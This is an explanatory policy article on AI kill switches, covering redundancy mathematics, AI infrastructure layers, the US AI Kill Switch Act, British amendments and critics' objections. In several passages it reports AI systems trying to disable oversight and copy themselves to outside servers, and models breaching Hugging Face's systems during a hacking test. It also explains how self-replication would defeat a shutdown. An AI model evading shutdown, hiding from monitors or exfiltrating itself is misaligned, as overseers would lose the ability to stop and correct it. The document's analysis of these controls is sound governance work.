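# Kill switches for AI and the decentralised infrastructure it runs on

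## Redundancy, control points and what a kill switch for AI would be

A kill switch for artificial intelligence is a technical or legal means of stopping an AI system on command. The term covers everything from limiting a system's access or computing power to shutting it down completely. Companies already build such controls for their own systems, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill from July 2026, would let the US government order companies to use them. A company can turn off individual servers, but no master switch exists because the strongest AI systems run across many computers, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

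A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system, and a working kill switch is one built on purpose. Engineers mostly try to avoid them, and software engineers treat one as a serious fault in a design. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they plan even for somebody pulling the power supply from some of their machines. Their usual remedy is redundancy, which means keeping more copies or routes than they need so that the service survives the loss of some.

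People who accept that much still disagree about what to do. Some want governments to build a central shutdown power, some want governments not to build one, and others want to spread the power to stop AI across many smaller controls. They disagree about whether anyone could shut off the network, whether AI is concentrated enough to be stopped at some other point, how much it costs to retrofit a control (add it to infrastructure already deployed without one), and how a switch affects the reliability of the systems around it. The engineering involved is older than the internet.

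### Baran's three networks

Paul Baran was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack, and compared three layouts. A centralised network is a star in which every station connects to one hub, so losing the hub cuts all the stations off from each other. A decentralised network joins several stars into a larger one, with an extra link or two. It does not depend on a single hub, but an attacker can still break it up by destroying a few well-chosen hubs. In a distributed network, the stations form a mesh in which each has links to several neighbours and none is more important than the rest.

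In everyday speech, people use "decentralised" for both of the last two layouts. The difference matters for shutdowns because five orders could stop a system with five hubs, even if it looks well spread out.

Baran preferred the mesh because it survived heavy damage at modest cost. He measured survival as the share of stations that were undamaged and still in contact with the largest surviving group. In simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, a network with about three times the minimum number of links lost almost nothing beyond the stations physically destroyed, until damage passed a threshold and the network quickly broke up. The links could also be cheap, because links that were down half the time did little harm when all stations were working. Each station chose its own routes from its recent record of traffic, so the design had no control point, a place where one party can restrict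 everything that passes through. Baran wrote that an enemy would have to pay "the price of destroying n of n stations", that is, all of them, to destroy such a system.

### The arithmetic of staying up and of shutting down

Suppose a service has $n$ copies, any one of which can carry the full load, and each is available with probability $a$. The service goes down only when all the copies are down together, which happens with probability $(1-a)^n$. It is therefore up with probability

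$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

A single copy at 99% availability is down for about three days and 15 hours a year, according to *Availability*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for its cloud customers. Three such copies give $1-0.01^3$, or 99.9999%, which is about half a minute of downtime a year. *Exponential Value at Linear Cost* (Brooker, 2023) explains that engineers find this so attractive because the cost grows linearly with the number of copies while the benefit grows exponentially. At 99% availability, each further copy divides the expected downtime by a hundred.

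Suppose an order to shut down the service stops each copy with probability $s$, independently of the others. The probability that it stops all $n$ copies is then $s^n$. If $s$ is 99%, that is about 90% for ten copies, 37% for a hundred and one in 23,000 for a thousand.

These figures measure complete success, which a shutdown does not always need. With a hundred copies, one survives on average, so capacity falls by 99%. That is enough for an operator who wants to end most use of a faulty service. But if the system can copy itself, or other people will copy it, one surviving copy may be enough to undo the shutdown. In one respect, copies of an AI model are also harder to deal with than Baran's stations, because a single copy works alone on adequate hardware, whereas his network became useless once damage had split it into small groups.

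Repeated attempts make a kill switch more likely to work. A second, independent attempt on every copy raises the chance of stopping each one from 99% to 99.99%, and the chance of stopping all hundred from 37% to 99%. Baran likewise calculated that an attacker would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, to cut a network in two across 32 links with better than 90% confidence, if each weapon had an even chance of destroying its target. But he added that the attack fails if the attacker does not know where all the links are. With software, finding the copies is probably harder than stopping them, since no number of further attempts will stop a copy that nobody has found. *Can't we just unplug it?* therefore treats locating and tracking each point of failure as a separate obstacle from hitting it.

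Both formulas assume independence: the failure of one copy must not make the failure of another more likely. Two years before his better-known memorandum, Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, had already made the exponential payoff conditional on this. Brooker shows how much rides on it by putting all the copies in one data centre, which is itself available with probability $D$. Availability then becomes

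$$D\,(1-(1-a)^n),$$

and no number of copies can lift it above $D$. With a data centre at 99.9%, the three copies that were down for half a minute a year are down for nearly nine hours. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly independent parts fail at the same time because they share something.

Redundant systems can also fail together because they share data. Google runs its cloud in separate regions, each with a program called Service Control that checks requests against quotas and policies. Google had released new code for this program region by region, as good practice requires, but all regions shared the same policy data. On 12 June 2025 a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the program in all of them, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). The copy of the report posted by Ventrata (2025), a Google customer,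 also mentions a "red-button" in the new code for turning off the part that failed. Such a button can shorten a common-cause failure, but it did not prevent this one.

Shared control software also makes a shutdown practical. Suppose a hundred copies all obey one control program, an order through that program stops every copy with probability $c$, and if it fails the operators go from copy to copy as before. The chance of complete success is now

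$$c+(1-c)\,s^n.$$

With $c$ at 90% and $s$ at 99%, this comes to about 94%, compared with 37% without the shared program. But one mistaken order, or one intruder, can then stop all hundred as well. Whether a designer should want more redundancy or less therefore depends on what the spare capacity is for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes independent fallbacks, which keep essential services going during a shutdown, from additional instances of the hazardous process, which make the shutdown harder to carry out.

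### The layers an AI system depends on

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's machines, and users reach it over the internet without holding the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Many users now also run an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools to carry out a task.

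| Layer | Who controls it | What a stop there does |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers and manufacturers until the sale, and governments through export rules; the owner afterwards | Cuts future supply; chips already sold go on working |
| Data centres and power | Cloud companies, AI developers with their own sites, electricity suppliers | Halts everything in the building, AI or not |
| Weights | The developer, if it has kept them private; every holder of a copy, if it has not | Removes only the copies within that party's reach |
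| Hosted service | The provider or its cloud partner | Cuts off all users of that service |
| Network | Many separate operators | Cuts access; the model can go on running behind the cut |
| Agent software | The person or firm that runs it | Halts that agent; the model stays available to others |

One proposal and one trend would change entries in this table. The proposal is a chip operating licence, an expiring authorisation without which an AI chip would not work. This would give someone control over chips after they are sold. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a version in 2024, and Axios reported that it would still need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. The trend, decentralised training, would make control harder. Developers train one model on computers in many places, connected by ordinary internet links and sometimes owned by different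 parties, so no single building runs the whole job.

A hosted model needs all the layers beneath it to work at once. AWS calls this a hard dependency and multiplies the availabilities, so a system at 99.99% that relies on two others at 99.99% can reach only 99.97%. Breaking one layer is therefore enough to stop the model. Within that layer, though, the $s^n$ problem applies again, with $n$ counting every substitute the operator could turn to, such as another data centre, cloud account or route. A layer makes a good control point when few substitutes exist and somebody knows where they all are.

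The network layer has the most substitutes. The internet is made up of autonomous systems, which are networks that each have one operator and one policy for routing traffic, such as an internet provider's or a university's. These networks use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and they route traffic between them using these announcements. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that machines use. Internet exchange points are sites where many networks connect to shared equipment and pass traffic directly to each other.

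In Baran's terms, the routes between autonomous systems look roughly like a mesh, though some nodes are very large. DNS is a hierarchy, with different operators responsible for the root, endings such as ".org" and individual names. An exchange point is a local hub. Operators can disrupt any of these, sometimes by accident. A company can also control its own network centrally while using a distributed protocol. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, keeps a single authoritative dataset of its addresses, and a change to it takes effect immediately across the company's global network and alters what its machines announce through BGP (Cloudflare, 2026).

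### Degrees of stopping, and what there is to stop

The mildest use of a kill switch is restriction, in which the operator blocks certain accounts or turns off one capability, such as running code. Throttling leaves the system available but gives it less computing power or lets it answer fewer requests. Suspension halts the system with the expectation that it will resume. A shutdown stops inference altogether. The House bill lists all these kinds of measures and adds another, which is moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Even a full shutdown under the bill is reversible in principle, because a company under an order must preserve the weights. The company itself would stop the system, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the bill creates no button in a government building.

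A kill switch can have a very small scope. MuleSoft, a division of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reports that it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Some controls, such as circuit breakers, need no operator at the moment of use. A circuit breaker is set up in advance to halt one part of a system when it crosses a limit, and people can reset it quickly.

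Arguments about kill switches often confuse stopping one model with stopping all advanced AI or shutting off the network. The provider of a hosted model knows where the copies run and already has software that controls them, so it mainly needs to build and test the switch. Stopping all advanced AI would require reaching every developer in every country and every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and nobody has a list of those copies. Shutting off the network would disrupt hospitals and banks as well as AI, and a model could still run inside its data centre. The difficulty of turning off the internet is therefore a poor reason to doubt that a company can turn off its own model, and a company's success in doing so would be weak evidence that a government could stop AI in general.

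The targets can also be hard to separate during an emergency. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. If a model's weights have reached machines that its developer does not run, an order to the developer affects only the developer's copies. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, since other programs and people may already have acted on its outputs. They consider the off switch a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure. It becomes less certain once the activity has spread to several systems and organisations, because somebody must first work out what to switch off.

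## The case for a government power to shut AI down

Supporters of a government shutdown power argue that it must exist before an emergency, because nobody can create it during one. They also argue that companies may hesitate to turn off a profitable system, and that advanced AI is still concentrated enough for an order to reach it. In the United States the main proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced on 23 July 2026. British legislators have proposed a similar power over data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI, wants governments to be able to halt the development of advanced AI.

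### Why act before the emergency

No US law requires developers of powerful AI models to keep a working means of stopping them, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The office cites two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities were so advanced that the Department of Commerce shut them down. The department had to use an export law, an approach the office calls awkward. Export law governs what foreigners may receive, so it is a poor fit for a system that endangers people at home.

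The risk that an AI system could copy itself is another reason for having the power ready. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. If a system did this outside a test and doubled its copies every day, and an order again had a 99% chance of stopping each copy, the chance of stopping them all would fall from 99% on the first day to 72% after five days, when there would be 32 copies, and to almost nothing after ten. The doubling rate is only an illustration, but it shows why supporters don't want to spend the first week of an emergency looking for legal authority.

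The argument about profit depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of causing harm $H$, and stopping it costs $C$ in lost business. Stopping it is worthwhile for society when $pH > C$. A company that bears all of $C$, but expects to pay only a fraction $f$ of the harm, gains from stopping only when

$$f\,pH > C.$$

If an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million. If the company running it expects to pay a tenth of that, or $10 million, and a shutdown would cost it $20 million, the company does better by leaving the system on.

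This argument rests on incentives, and Lieu and Moran's announcement cites no company that refused to stop a dangerous model. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and one of their supporters, compares shutdown controls to the brakes on a car and expects developers who have them to win customers from those who don't. Customers may well pay for a switch, but they have less reason to want the developer to use it, since they lose the service too.

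A shutdown order also needs somebody to carry it out, and at present only a few organisations could. Training the strongest models costs more than most organisations can afford, and many of those models are available only as hosted services. The computing infrastructure is also concentrated. In a Commons debate of 16 June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel said that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market and contains most of the UK's data centres. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited an official estimate that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Onwurah was complaining that this makes British public services fragile, but the same concentration makes an AI system easier to stop. If that concentration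 may not last, there is reason to act soon.

### From California's shutdown clause to the federal bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping a model's training and every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, but the clause left the decision to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by cost and size without considering how risky their use was.

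The federal bill also selects systems by cost, and it adds an order from the government. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced. As drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. A company that earns enough from a product built on somebody else's model would qualify too.

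Because the first threshold is in dollars, the amount of computing it represents rises as cloud prices fall. $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours at $2 each and 100 million at $1, so a developer could build a model of the same size for half the price and stay below the threshold. The bill does let the Secretary of Homeland Security revise the definitions, by rule, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how developers make their weights available.

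A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention stopping a training run.

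It also does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. That is a serious omission if the purpose is to have a working switch before an emergency, since a company may not learn that its switch is faulty until it needs it. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due 90 days after enactment and the voluntary standards for shutting systems down are due after 180. Companies could therefore be required to have a switch three months before the government publishes its advice on how to build one.

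### When the government could give the order

The Secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
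- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm. The fourth is broad, and its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Read literally, it could also cover a shopping agent that pursues the wrong goal without hurting anyone. The main protection against overreaction is then the requirement that an order be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

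The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest, because the government could use it only after an incident had happened. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but the phrase "credible risk" appears only in the passage on the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the list of incidents does not include an advanced ability to hack. If those models had merely been capable of an attack, the Secretary would apparently have had no grounds for an order, and the government would have had to rely on its export law again.

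The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their consent. The company carries out the order itself, and must keep the system's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department then verifies this, for example by an audit or on-site inspection, and reports to Congress. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

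A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The order stays in force while the Secretary considers the request. This is right for a system that is copying itself, since in the earlier example a five-day delay reduced the chance of complete success from 99% to 72%. But a company under a mistaken order could lose its service for days before anybody had to answer it.

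The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine is roughly 15 times what it would gain by defying an order. But $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earns more than that from a system could pay the maximum fine and still have revenue left. The largest providers therefore have the weakest financial reason to obey. For them, the Attorney General's power to seek relief in federal court is probably more important, because a court can order compliance.

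The bill had not left the House Homeland Security Committee by 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not enact it by then, he will have to introduce it again. His position has improved, though, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November and will hold the majority from January. Besides Moran, the bill's Republican supporters include Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, whom PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists as a cosponsor from September.

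### The Hugging Face breach under the bill's own definitions

Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Lieu's office named the breach as one of the two incidents behind the bill, though the bill might not have applied to it.

The breach began during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. All four kinds of covered incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill concerns systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the model in question. But according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI attributed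 the breach to both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released.

The bill could cover an unreleased model, because its definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing power. A company that qualifies because of one product must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a model still in the laboratory. The exclusion for testing may be a bigger obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that "other structured testing" is not limited to controlled environments, and that the models were hacking because they had been instructed to as part of the test.

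The exclusion is sensible because developers provoke models into sabotage and concealment to learn whether they are capable of it, and without an exclusion every successful test could become a reportable incident. Congress could keep that protection and still cover a case like this one by ending the exclusion once a system's actions affect computers outside the test.

Better definitions would not solve every timing problem. Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and during that week the department might not have known which company to give an order to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that he doubts the government could use such a law quickly enough against intrusions of this kind (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

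A developer that only publishes its weights for others to download also falls outside the bill. It offers no hosted service, so it fails the second condition however capable its model is. A company that both publishes weights and hosts the model may qualify, but it could obey an order in full while downloaded copies kept running. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

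The revenue condition may create a gap even among the large commercial providers, because it counts revenue from the previous calendar year. If this is read literally, a model launched in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so it would not bring its provider under the bill until 2028, when a newer model might have replaced it. The gap disappears if the condition refers to all of a company's large systems together, which is probably what the sponsors intend. The Secretary could clarify this by rule, but it would be safer for Congress to clarify it in the bill itself.

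### The British amendments

British ministers lack a comparable power. Sobel told the Commons on 2 June 2026 that most people would be surprised to learn there is "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He proposed to create such a power by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on the security of essential digital systems. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked on the proposal with him (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

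The argument in Britain is partly about sovereignty. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, as saying that the country "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot shut down a threat within its own territory. Without that power, a British minister has to rely on an American developer, or on the US government, to shut down the developer's model. British law can reach equipment in Britain, whoever owns it.

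Sobel's text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving "last-resort powers" to the Secretary of State, who could then order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre makes available to many people or to essential services. There must be reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life.

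Unlike H.R. 9917, the British text has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it could apply to a small company or to a data centre that runs an open-weight model. It also covers people who use AI as a weapon as well as systems that act by themselves, and the catastrophe need not have happened yet, as long as it is reasonably likely. H.R. 9917 leaves the company to carry out an order, but the British regulations could let officials themselves close premises and turn systems off if they believe that an operator is breaking the rules or is about to.

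The amendment also covers rehearsal, which the American bill leaves out. Data centres used for AI would need shutdown equipment and a secure channel for receiving the order, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. After a real shutdown, an operator could not resume until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. These duties follow directly from the argument that the ability to stop AI must exist before it is needed.

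The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials intervened directly, they would have to give the operator written notice and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation. H.R. 9917 does not provide for compensation. The British text sets out these rights for direct interventions but includes no equivalent right to appeal against the original shutdown direction.

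When the bill reached the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version extends the duties from data centres to companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale. It also sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to make the required preparations, whereas the American bill relies on civil penalties.

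The revised Lords version comes closer to covering a case like the Hugging Face breach. Sobel's text applies only if many people or essential services can use the AI system behind the emergency. The Lords version instead requires the system to operate from a data centre, so it could cover an unreleased model that compromised an important British network and created a catastrophic risk.

Under both versions, a shutdown would still require a compromise of some kind. In remarks reported in TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Clement-Jones said he wanted to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical national infrastructure, but the power would become available only after an AI system had got into at least one important network. Sobel said that his amendment would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, but its text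 includes such AI only among the dangers on which ministers must report every six months. Training a model that had not yet attacked anything would not meet the conditions for a shutdown.

The government rejected the proposal on 11 September 2026 (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Sobel was by then planning a separate AI Security Bill that would in effect halt the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

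### MIRI's Off Switch

MIRI starts with the danger of developing the systems at all, which the American and British texts leave until later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue that the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. If they are right, a switch that works only after deployment would offer little protection, because a sufficiently capable system might escape or resist control before anyone declared an incident.

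Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment internationally, and "Halt" for the later decision to use it. This distinction has a political advantage, because a government that doubts the danger today can help build the capacity as insurance without agreeing to stop anything yet. Barnett and Scher themselves favour going on to a halt. They compare this course with three others: a national project in which the United States races for control of advanced AI, a lightly regulated world like the present one, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. They find the risk in all three unacceptable.

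Barnett, Scher and their colleague David Abecassis set out the practical measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Governments would track advanced chips and gather them in a limited number of registered data centres, which inspectors could visit. They would monitor what the chips were computing to tell forbidden training runs from permitted work. They would control the factories and specialised equipment that make new chips, since otherwise a country or company could replace what the agreement had shut down. They would also protect model weights from theft, limit their release and track research that might make dangerous systems cheaper to build. Some of this depends on hardware controls, such as chip operating licences, that manufacturers would still have to develop and install.

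The plan requires much more of governments than H.R. 9917, which needs one American department and the cooperation of a few companies. An Off Switch needs at least the United States and China to accept inspections of an industry that both regard as vital to their security, and each would want proof that the other was not training models in secret. Whether that is worth attempting depends heavily on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten will accept far more intrusive inspections than someone who puts it at one in a million.

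Yet part of MIRI's list would be useful even for a more limited power, because officials who want to stop a system have to know where it could be running. Neither H.R. 9917 nor the British amendments would create a register of the chips capable of running it.

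## The case against a central switch

Even with a complete register of chips, officials would know only where an AI system could run, and many of those places would be in other countries. The British government rejected a shutdown power largely because AI systems would keep running abroad. Other critics would object even to a switch that could reach every system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks it would make companies complacent, and Nvidia warns that attackers could take it over. Civil-liberties groups and developers of decentralised AI worry about how its rightful holder would use it.

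### A national order and an international technology

A government spokesperson said on 11 September 2026 that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, LBC reported. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece on UnHerd, that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own. If a dangerous model were running in Virginia, a British order could cut off British users without stopping the model from attacking British networks.

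This is a good answer to anyone who wants Britain to stop AI in general, but the amendment was about a particular system or data centre in an emergency. The gap in ministers' powers that Lord Clement-Jones wanted to close remains even if most dangerous systems are abroad.

How much the gap matters depends on where the systems are and whether they can move. Suppose that a share $q$ of the AI emergencies affecting a country involve a system running on its own territory, that an order stops such a system with probability $s$, and that a stopped system starts again abroad with probability $r$. The power then ends a share

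$$q\,s\,(1-r)$$

of the emergencies. If $q$ is 20%, $s$ is 90% and $r$ is 50%, that is 9%. A country that hosts the system in 80% of cases would get 36% from the same power. The numbers are invented, but they show why the objection is much stronger against a British switch than an American one. They also show that limited reach doesn't make a switch worthless, since a 9% chance of ending a catastrophe could justify a cheap power that officials almost never use.

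The government offered defence and research instead. It said that companies were responsible for developing their products safely, that its AI Security Institute would study emerging risks, and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen essential services. As introduced, the bill let the Technology Secretary order specific measures against credible cyber threats to national security, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Examples include closer monitoring and segmenting a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Such measures protect the likely victims, so they can help wherever the attacking system is running.

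The research depends on foreign companies' cooperation. LBC also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and given it only to vetted American organisations. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko that concern statutory powers for the institute. A government that relies on testing instead of a switch has a strong reason to want such powers, because it cannot prepare for the risks of a model it has never examined.

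Ministers moved in that direction during the autumn. On 8 September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Alex Sobel's separate bill against superintelligent AI but was considering narrower national security measures. On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would settle the details, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

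Smith describes the new clause as much broader than that. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a foreign developer because a British energy company or data centre used its model, even if the model was open-weight. In less than six weeks, the government had therefore gone from arguing that Britain could do little about AI developed elsewhere to seeking authority over the companies that develop it. The two positions are compatible, because a company that wants British customers has a reason to submit to an inspection over several months, whereas a shutdown order has to work within hours. But the clause weakens any suggestion that foreign developers are beyond the reach of British law.

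Smith objects that with more regulation, Britain could lose access to models it needs for its own defence. The piece cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain had neither a kill switch nor the new clause at the time, so we can't infer from the 7% figure how much extra delay either would cause. The EU's higher figure is a reason for caution, though the EU differs from Britain in other ways besides its AI rules.

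Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes the bill at its report stage in the House of Lords, after committee debates on AI. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the new clause, because the government had introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments. The Commons must also agree to anything the Lords add. The new clause gives ministers ways to learn about dangerous systems and put pressure on their developers, but according to Smith it does not include an emergency shutdown.

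### What a mandate does to companies' incentives

Thierer doubts that officials could act in time under H.R. 9917, the American kill-switch bill. He also told Reason that the government was "far more likely" to misuse the law or create unforeseen problems with it. His main worry is that, when there is no emergency, companies could aim only to meet the legal standard, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

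Suppose one developer would rehearse a shutdown every month without any law and another would never rehearse. A law that requires one rehearsal a year would improve the second company's practice. It may also make the first less careful, if customers and courts treat compliance as proof of safety and give no credit for the other eleven rehearsals. Whether the public is safer depends on which company runs the more dangerous system. A minimum standard works well if accidents come mainly from the least careful companies, but the most capable models probably belong to large developers that already do more than a new law would require.

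Supporters can reply that Thierer expects too much from competition. He would prefer companies to compete on safety, but customers mostly pay for safety that benefits them. Hugging Face suffered the July breach as a bystander to OpenAI's test, and a developer's customers have little reason to pay extra to protect bystanders. A mandate can partly correct this weak incentive, even if it leads a few careful companies to make less effort.

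Mark Beall, one of the bill's supporters, says that shutdown controls attract customers. If so, many companies would build them voluntarily, which would weaken the case for a mandate. If not, Thierer's hope that companies will compete on safety also looks less realistic.

Thierer also fears that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage, since American law does not govern Chinese systems. He compares AI with drones, where the US required years of approvals and China, with looser rules, came to dominate the market. The comparison fits this bill poorly. Needing approval to fly a drone delays every new product, but H.R. 9917 would let a developer release a model without approval, as long as it could turn the model off. The cost of building that control might still matter.

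Thierer notes that in the Hugging Face breach the system was by most accounts "directed to do something, and then did it", and found security weaknesses on the way. He does not think this justifies a compulsory switch. The breach is weak evidence of an AI system rebelling against its instructions, but a system that gets into somebody else's computers while following a badly bounded instruction still needs to be stopped, and the developer can usually do that fastest. The better defence of the bill is therefore that it would make companies keep a working control for their own use, with a government order as a backup.

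### Nvidia and the Clipper chip

A switch inside the chips could stop a system even if its operator refused to shut it down. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, rejected the idea in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber said that Nvidia's chips did not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways around a system's security), because nobody can build a weakness that only the right people will use. He said such controls would help hackers and create single points of failure.

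Reber anticipated the reply that people already accept remote controls on their phones, such as the feature that erases a stolen one. He argued that the owner chooses and controls that feature, whereas a switch built into a chip would be a flaw the owner could not remove. He compared buying such a chip to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

His historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held part of a copy. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen to a call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to prevent them from doing so. Each call began with a block of data that identified the key investigators needed, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm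 that the block was genuine. Because the checksum had only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible values, a caller could try random blocks until one passed, and then hold an encrypted call that investigators could not unlock. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the scheme within a few years.

Clipper supports Reber's case less directly than he suggests. Blaze's method let users keep the encryption while avoiding the government's access, but it did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. The closest lesson for AI chips is that the people a control is meant to restrain will look for a way around it, and a small design mistake may be enough to give them one.

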